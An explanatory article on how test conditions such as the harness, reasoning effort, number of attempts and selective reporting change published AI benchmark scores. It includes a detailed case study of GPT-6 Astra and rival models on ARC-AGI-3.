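# How the test conditions AI laboratories choose change their published benchmark scores

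## What goes into a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that people use to measure and compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model got right. When a laboratory such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes a launch table of the model's benchmark scores, often beside those of older and rival models. Many of these scores are self-reported, meaning that the company that built the model also ran the test.

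A benchmark score depends on the model, the benchmark and the test conditions. These conditions include how long the model may work, what software surrounds it, how many attempts it gets and what counts as a correct answer. Changing one of them can raise or lower the same model's score by several points, which may be more than the gap between two competing models. In its own tests, a laboratory usually sets these conditions, and it decides afterwards which results to publish.

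### From one question to a percentage

A benchmark might consist of 500 tasks, each a small program with a bug and an instruction to fix it. The tester first has to choose a model, and a product name alone does not identify one, because laboratories save many versions, called checkpoints, as they train a model. The checkpoint tested may differ from the one that customers later buy. The tester also decides whether to leave on the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can make it fail a task. The tester then chooses the task subset, which may be all 500 tasks or fewer, perhaps to save money or because some tasks would not run on the available machines.

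Each task reaches the model inside a prompt, the text that explains the job and the form the answer should take. A multiple-choice question needs little else. To fix a bug, though, the model has to open files, run the program and read the error messages, and a language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model during a test, and it handles prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rules. It controls what the model sees at each step, carries out the commands the model writes, and ends the run. In a long session, it may pass the model's private thinking from one step to the next (retained reasoning) or discard it. It may also summarise older parts of the session so that they still fit in the model's working context (compaction). OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that its model GPT-5.5 did better on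 long simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction.

Two settings control how much work the model does. Reasoning effort, with values such as low, high or max, sets how much it thinks before it answers or acts. The token budget caps how much text it may read and write on a task, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI cites a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget, so even the best result was not an upper limit.

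Sampling temperature controls how random a language model's output is. The model writes one token at a time, drawing each at random from the likely candidates, and a higher temperature makes less likely candidates come up more often. Even at temperature zero, when the model should always choose the most likely token, the same prompt can produce different outputs, partly because servers process many users' requests in batches and the batching slightly alters the arithmetic.

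A benchmark score also depends on the computers used. A company that hosts a model may allow it less context than another host does, or store its numbers at lower precision, and either choice can make the model worse. The computer on which the model's programs run also matters. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of software tasks, with the same model, harness and tasks, and varied only the computing resources that each task could use. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Some of that gain came from fewer crashes, but the extra resources also made the test easier. Once tasks had more than three times the recommended resources, successes rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6, because the model could now do things like install large software packages that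 had previously exhausted the memory.

When the model stops, a scoring rule turns its work into a mark. If the task is to fix a bug, the rule is typically a set of automatic checks that the repaired program must pass. For an essay question, a second model may judge the answer. If the tester gave the model several attempts at each task, the tester has to combine the marks for those attempts before averaging over tasks.

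Nearly all of these choices appear in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, sorts the choices into benchmark set-up and model access.

### A model's score and a system's score

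The harness affects performance on tasks with many steps so much that a score reflects the model and harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the score as B(M, H), the benchmark result of model M under harness H, and complain that scores are usually published with only M named.

There are two defensible ways to compare two such results. A tester can run both models in one harness, with the same tasks, budget and scoring, and credit the difference to the models. Or the tester can run each model in the harness that suits it best, which compares two whole systems, and OpenAI recommends labelling this "system-to-system". A shared harness may lack a feature that one model depends on, and so understate what that model can do. Its ranking also holds only for that harness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a harness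 with a self-checking step will help an overconfident model more than a cautious one, so a different harness could reverse the order.

The choice depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone buying a finished coding product cares about the whole system, while someone asking whether a new model is better than an old one needs both tested with the same harness. A table can mislead readers if it compares one model's system score with a rival's score from a plain shared harness and labels both columns only with the model names.

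A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting a model's best performance. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so a laboratory that tunes the harness for its own model isn't necessarily doing anything wrong. But the result is then hard to compare with the score of a rival model that didn't receive the same effort.

### Who runs the test

The developer sees and controls more than anyone else. It has access to unreleased checkpoints and the model's private reasoning, it can reserve hardware for the test, and it can see a result before deciding whether to share it.

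A benchmark's owner controls the tasks and the scoring rule, and can keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them. In July 2026, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a testing programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, uses datasets developers cannot access. An owner that also runs an official leaderboard can set the same conditions for every entry. To test a commercial model, however, the owner normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers.

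Outside evaluators choose their own harness, prompts and number of attempts, but they see only as much of the model as the developer exposes. OpenAI says it has given the evaluation groups METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5. Outsiders also have less control over the hardware that runs the model. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it has not formally measured the effect. A developer can avoid this by using dedicated hardware, which an outsider can't easily do.

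The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that outside evaluators compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, in case a faulty server has weakened the model. This is sensible, but it means that an independent re-run, a test of the same model on the same benchmark by someone other than its developer, may not be wholly independent, because the evaluator has used the developer's score to check the set-up.

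### One attempt, several attempts and votes

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. In a majority vote, the model also makes several attempts, but the tester scores only its most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this method and found that accuracy kept improving as the number of sampled answers went from 1 to 40.

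These measures can give very different numbers for the same model. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its attempts are independent.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Majority of three | 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 | 64.8% |
| Majority of five | 0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² | 68.3% |
| Pass@5 | 1 − 0.4⁵ | 99.0% |

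The 99% is almost meaningless here, since flipping a coin would score 96.9% on the same measure. Pass@k makes more sense where the user can recognise a correct answer, such as a program that passes its checks. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe it as the best of k samples picked by an oracle that already knows the checks. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the sample to which the model had given the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5%. A user with no way to check the answers would therefore have missed much of the gain from 100 attempts.

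A majority vote doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a user could copy the method at several times the cost of a single answer. It helps only where the right answer is already the model's most likely one. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over five answers is correct only 31.7% of the time.

A reader also cannot convert pass@1 into pass@k with the formula in the table, because real tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the coding model Devstral-2 ten times on the 500 software tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Its pass@1 was 63.5%. If every task had the same chance of success, pass@5 would have been 99.4%, but it was 76.2%. The model solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never, and retries make little difference on either kind. The standard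 method estimates pass@k for each task separately, then averages over all tasks. If c of m attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate for that task is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the m include at least one success, which is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

### How precise the percentage is

Even with every condition fixed, a score is an estimate. If a model gets a share p of n tasks right, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, that is 1.8 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error beside the score and calculating a 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here is 76.5% to 83.5%.

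For two models near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, √2 times that of a single score, so a gap has to reach about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models task by task can detect smaller gaps, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models, but it requires both models' results on each task, not just their overall percentages. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models this way in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the difference was close to that of a single score, which would lower the threshold here to about 3.5 points.

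The standard error combines two kinds of noise. One comes from which tasks were selected, since another 500 equally suitable bugs might have been slightly easier. The other comes from differences between runs, because the model answers the same task differently each time. Their variances (the squares of their standard errors) add up to the total variance. In the Devstral-2 test, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, which leaves about 1.9 points from task selection. Across twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature, they found standard deviations between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the variation remained even at temperature zero.

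Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise between runs. In a case Miller works out, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, four attempts per task halve the total variance, and no number of attempts can remove more than two-thirds of it. He also warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, since that can change the score itself. For example, if a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and one, it averages 66.7% with normal sampling. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, and its score rises to 75%.

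The sources of noise that matter depend on the claim being made. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Someone claiming that a model did better on a particular set of 500 bugs only has to account for noise between runs, but someone claiming that it is better at fixing bugs in general also has to account for which bugs were chosen for the test.

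### Publishing the best of several runs

Suppose a laboratory tries n equally good settings, such as different prompts, runs each once on the same tasks, and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true score plus some luck, good or bad, so the highest is likely to come from a lucky run. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation s between runs, the published score will on average exceed the true score by c(n) × s, where c(n) is a factor that increases with n.

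The higher of two results equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is correct in expectation, and the expected gap is 2s/√π, or 1.13s, so c(2) is half of 1.13, about 0.56. For six runs c is about 1.27, and for 27 runs about 2.0. If s is 1.5 points, a value within the range that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the same model's published score will on average be too high by 0.8 points with two runs, 1.9 with six and 3.0 with 27. With six runs, the chance that the best result is no higher than the true score is 1 in 64.

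Settings are seldom equal, so some of the winner's lead may be real. Looking for a better prompt is ordinary elicitation, but it is a mistake to choose the winner and report its score from the same run. A fresh run of the winning setting removes the luck of the first run, though the setting may still happen to suit those particular tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells evaluators to tune on one part of the benchmark and report results only from another, typically 20 to 30% of the tasks, kept unseen during tuning. It ranks failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. Without that record, outsiders do not know n, the number of settings tried, and cannot work out how much to subtract from the score to correct for luck.

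## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, published twelve scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%. ARC Prize changed only the reasoning effort and the harness between runs, and the harness accounted for most of the difference in scores.

### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

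ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games that ARC Prize invented for the benchmark. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo button and a click on a chosen cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned earlier. The games are turn-based, so time spent thinking does not affect the score.

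The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number needed by people who are also new to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, gives the formula. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the human baseline h for each level is roughly the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that finishes the level in m actions scores (h/m)², with a cap on the credit for beating people, and a level it does not finish scores zero. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%. ARC Prize ends an attempt at five times the baseline, when finishing the level would score only 4%. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the last level counts for a third of the score and the first for a fifteenth.

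ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which are semi-private. It has to send these games to the developers' servers, so some leakage is possible. The last 55 are fully private and are used for a prize competition. The official leaderboard never shows scores from the public set, because anyone can study those games in advance. To demonstrate this problem, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all 25 by replaying human players' moves.

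### Why the official harness did so little

ARC Prize wanted to test how a model handles a problem nobody has prepared it for. A harness built for these games could contain its designer's ideas about how to win them, and the score would then partly reflect those ideas. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The paper compares this to a person entering the testing centre with no briefing. It also describes the official tests as using no harness, although some software still had to pass the grids to the model and determine what it could remember.

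The prompt stated that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could keep notes by writing them in its reply. ARC Prize later reworded the prompt to invite this more explicitly, and linked to the new wording in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a score of 1.5% for that Claude model. Earlier scores, such as the 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, may therefore come from slightly different conditions.

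### The dispute of July 2026

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July 2026, scored 7.8%, a record at the time. On 24 July Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times as high, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its model's poor result to the official harness.

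OpenAI's staff had examined the model's attempts and found that it reasoned at length before each move but made little progress. They attributed this to two features of the harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. On the next turn, the model received its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again. Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model also lost access to its early moves.

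OpenAI then ran the model through its Responses API, an interface for software developers, with two settings turned on. These settings, retained reasoning and compaction, let the model keep its earlier plans and at least a summary of its old moves. OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in its coding agent Codex, and trains its models to work this way. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

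The two runs also differed slightly in how much text the model could see, because OpenAI set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers this difference minor because most of the text is game grids, where each character is one token. It also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48%. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, it means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

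François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes his reply. He ruled out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose API settings if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on. He admitted that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the settings and cost are clear to readers.

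Chollet's rule is more consistent with the April paper than it may seem. The paper accepted that a model might use its own tools behind a general-purpose API, where ARC Prize could not see them, and predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up behind such APIs. If OpenAI had built retained reasoning into the API so that no customer could turn it off, ARC Prize would presumably have tested the model that way from the start.

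OpenAI's new 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the public set of games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the semi-private set, which is used for the verified scores listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The Decoder compared the two scores and described GPT-5.6 Sol as ahead, but GPT-5.6 Sol's only score on the semi-private games was 7.8%.

With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had multiplied both scores by the same factor, its semi-private score would have been about 22%, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess because the gain could easily differ between the sets. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. The April paper describes the private games as much more difficult, whereas ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says that the public games are harder and that semi-private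 scores should be higher.

ARC Prize also did not test Opus 5 with any comparable settings from Anthropic. It ran the model only at high effort because the testing window was short, so 30.2% may not have been Opus 5's best result even with the official harness. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of API that lacked features already present in Claude's. If it had, the official comparison was uneven too. OpenAI showed convincingly that the harness had held its own model back, but the July figures are not enough to determine which company's model was better at the games.

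### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize responded by adding a second official harness, and it explains how the two differ in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is minimal, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing memory, which for GPT-6 Astra are compaction and retained reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize ran the model on the semi-private games with each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

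| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

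The headline comparison is between the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort, switching from the Standard harness to the adapter adds 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low. Across effort levels, scores vary by 45 points in the Standard harness but only about three in the adapter. With no reasoning effort, the adapter run scored 96.7%, 34 points above the model's best score in the Standard harness, which came at maximum effort.

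More reasoning effort did not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this, but the cause may be that the harness keeps the model's visible replies and discards its private reasoning. With reasoning turned off, the model has to do any thinking in its visible reply, where it is kept. At low effort, it may do that thinking privately and lose it. At higher settings, it may think well enough on each turn to make up for the loss. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

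Each cell is a single run, because ARC Prize does not average repeated runs. It also gives no error bars, but the scoring range limits how much luck can matter. Each game's score is between 0% and 100%, so for an average near 60% over 55 games, the standard deviation between runs can be at most about 6.6 points. It is probably well below that, because some games are reliably easy or hard for a given model. Even at the limit, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so luck cannot plausibly explain a 36-point gap between the harnesses. Luck could explain why max beat xhigh by 3.4 points in the Standard harness, and why high beat max in the adapter. The gap of nearly 18 points between none and low is probably real, because it is about twice the largest standard deviation possible for it.

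In the adapter, every step up in effort made the run cheaper, and in the Standard harness the max run cost about half as much as the run with no reasoning. This is probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer moves, and each move requires another paid request. The adapter saved money in the same way. In a comparison limited to the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved in both harnesses, including public games, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

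ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, at max effort in the adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses.

### The $10,000 limit

The testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than that. Yet all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs went over the limit. The cheapest cost $17,332, and the total was about $358,500. When Claude Opus 4.8 went over $10,000 earlier, ARC Prize announced that it would set a hard maximum for each game.

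Neither the policy nor the Astra article mentions an exception. Under the policy, ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices and accepts API credits from laboratories, so it may not have spent the full published amounts. That may explain how a small non-profit could afford the tests, but not why the limit did not apply. The leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong, so if ARC Prize stopped a rival model's run at $10,000 but let GPT-6 Astra continue, the rival would lose points for games it never played.

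### One row in OpenAI's launch table

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and leaves the other three models blank. All three scores are ARC Prize results on the semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter at high effort, because OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort. The other two scores date from July, when ARC Prize had only its minimal harness.

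In a footnote to the 99.9%, OpenAI says that it ran its new model in its own API harness, with two settings changed to bring the test closer to real use. It says these changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which is true and is the condition Chollet had set. But it does not mention there that the other two models ran without such settings. In July OpenAI had argued that the official harness badly understated GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. In September it printed that same low score, without a warning, next to the score of a new model tested without that handicap.

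OpenAI had no adapter score for GPT-5.6 Sol it could fairly have used, because the 38.3% came from the public games. But it could have used GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness, which ARC Prize published on launch day. The row would then have shown 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra would still have led easily, but its lead over Opus 5 would have been 32.5 points instead of 69.7. The announcement's claim that the model "saturates" the benchmark would also have been harder to make.

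TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many outlets made the mismatched comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, and admits that TNW did so in its own launch coverage. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that the model was effectively at human parity on the benchmark, a statement that also rests on the adapter runs. ARC Prize's own article, however, gives both sets of results and says that it is not claiming the model has reached human-level general intelligence.

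### Later models and the ranking

By late November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of models and scores, gives 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The list has one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and does not name the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores in both harnesses for two of the listed models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it.

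*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a Standard score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Faisal reports 81.2%. Both are far below the 97.72% on ARC Prize's list. The list's figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter results, so ARC Prize almost certainly ran Claude with an adapter too. The table below assumes that it did.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
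|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with adapters but 9 to 11 points behind it in the Standard harness. Either lead could be luck, because single runs on 55 games can differ by this much. The harness has a much clearer effect on the spread of scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon are about 30 points apart in the Standard harness but practically tied with adapters. Adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they can no longer show whether a new model is better than the last one.

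After its September results, ARC Prize promised to label each score with its harness. An unlabeled list can mislead readers in the same way as OpenAI's table. The list gives Claude Opus 5 30.16% and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model from a cheaper line, 72.44%, but readers cannot tell from it alone how much of that rise came from the model.

### Which harness is fairer

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness allows an "apples-to-apples comparison across providers", and that a future system with general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions. The first point is strong. When every model gets the same prompt and limits, a provider cannot gain by building better software around its model. The Standard harness also keeps the test open to companies that have no adapter, and lets readers compare this year's models with last year's, as long as ARC Prize doesn't change the prompt.

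But the same rules can lower one model's score more than another's. A model that has learned to plan in private reasoning loses its plans after every move, while a model that writes long visible replies keeps most of what it has worked out. The Standard harness therefore partly tests whether a model habitually writes good notes, which is a real skill but a different one from learning a new game.

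The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad or code interpreter, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after each action has a harder task than they did. Since developers can turn on both settings through the ordinary API, the adapter score is also closer to what a customer would get.

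Testing each model with its own provider's software has drawbacks. ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, so it has to trust that the software does only what OpenAI describes. A provider can also improve the adapter without changing the model, and the score would rise as if the model had improved. The adapter result is still the better evidence of whether a system can learn these games as efficiently as people, and GPT-6 Astra can. For comparing models, the Standard scores are a better starting point, although they understate some models' abilities more than others'.

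### Stronger harnesses and other benchmarks

The Provider Adapter contains nothing specific to the games. Harnesses with more built into them have produced even larger changes, though less consistently. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. A harness from a Duke University team let the model write Python code to search the record of its moves. On a version of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize took this as evidence that a specially built harness does not carry over to new problems. The TR87 result also shows that a model that scores 0% on a game may be capable of a near-perfect score under different test conditions.

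Since then, outside companies have reported near-perfect results with their own harnesses. TNW says that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness Nvidia built, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a similar result for a general-purpose kit for building agents. Outsiders normally have access only to the public games, so these results are not comparable with ARC Prize's semi-private scores.

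The prize competition is a more controlled example because its entrants face hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It used an open-weight model (one anyone can download), compressed to run on a single graphics card for nine hours. The harness had the model test its ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then save files it could reread later, containing the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and any useful programs. The score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, but the games and rules were different, and Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, so it doesn't show that the smaller model is better. It does suggest again that a model needs a way to keep what it learns about a game.

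The choice of harness also has large effects on scores outside ARC-AGI-3. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined τ-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools while following a company's rules in conversations with customers. Switching between the benchmark's four harnesses changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and also changed the models' ranking.

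They found a more extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, which requires collecting trade records from a data service that sometimes fails and sometimes returns duplicates. Claude and the Chinese model Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, while a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result by itself, which left almost no decisions to the models. Two open models, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, received the same scores on one of the tasks.

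The scoring rule checked the format of the answer and the model's account of its own work, but didn't compare the records with the correct ones. As a result, a set of invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the right answer. The researchers then required the model to handle the failures and duplicates itself, and changed the marking to compare its records with the true ones. Neither change was enough alone, but with both in place, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 down to zero for the two open models.

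## Reasoning effort: the GPT-6 Astra launch figures

GPT-6 Astra's published score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was achieved at high effort. OpenAI chose that score by a rule it states below the score tables in its launch post: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." How much this rule raises a score depends on how effort affects performance on each test and how many effort levels OpenAI tried.

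### What an effort setting changes

A higher effort setting makes the model write more private reasoning before it answers a question. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, gives figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model whose effort setting is a number. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens.

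On tasks with many steps, the model also takes more steps at higher effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort level. To measure the cost of effort that brings no benefit, they looked at tasks a model solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 to $1.24. The model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and each call resent the growing session record, so the charge for reading text more than tripled. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest effort level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

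Turning reasoning off can increase costs. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, cost 4.6 times as much with no reasoning as it did at low effort, and made 21.5 calls per task instead of 5.4.

More tokens also mean a longer wait. Sun and colleagues priced the user's time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. When Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, ran Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost at each setting they compared.

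A token budget stops a model at a set number of tokens, even if it has not finished the task. Models tend to use more tokens at maximum effort, so a model may run out on a task it would have finished at a lower setting.

### "High" at different companies

Companies produce effort levels in different ways, so "high" does not necessarily mean the same amount of thinking in two models. In GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, "high" is the lowest setting with reasoning turned on. Sun and colleagues list several of the methods companies use. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in the prompt. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a thinking budget, and the software interrupts the model when it reaches the limit. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that exceeded a token budget.

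Default effort settings also differ between companies. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sent requests without an effort setting and checked how the companies' servers handled them. GPT-5.6 models ran at medium. Anthropic documents high as the default for Claude Fable 5, and a request to turn off that model's thinking was rejected. An outside tester who leaves the setting alone would therefore compare GPT-5.6 at medium with Claude Fable 5 at high.

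Researchers who try to match the levels across labs have to decide for themselves which ones are equivalent. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) treated "xhigh" on Anthropic's models and "high" on OpenAI's as the same condition, and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call. In the earlier *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used a software library that set "high" for Claude models at 4,096 tokens. They could not say how this compared with OpenAI's levels, because OpenAI does not publish its token limits. Tokens used or dollars spent are a better basis for comparison than the names of the levels.

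### When the maximum is harmless

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists five effort levels for GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize also ran it with no reasoning. If five settings are equally good, the earlier formula for publishing the best of n runs gives an average excess of 1.16 times the standard deviation between runs, or 1.7 points when the standard deviation is 1.5 points. But effort levels are often not equally good, and a setting that is far behind will not get the top score by luck.

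Suppose that two levels have true scores d points apart, and that the luck in each run follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. The higher of the two results will on average exceed the better level's true score by

s√2 × φ(z) − d × Φ(−z), where z = d/(s√2).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under the curve to the left of −z. If s is 1.5, the excess is 0.8 points when the two levels are equally good, 0.2 when they are 2 points apart, and less than 0.01 when they are 5 points apart. The rule therefore adds almost nothing when one level is clearly the best, but roughly 0.8 to 1.3 points when two or three levels are about equal at the top.

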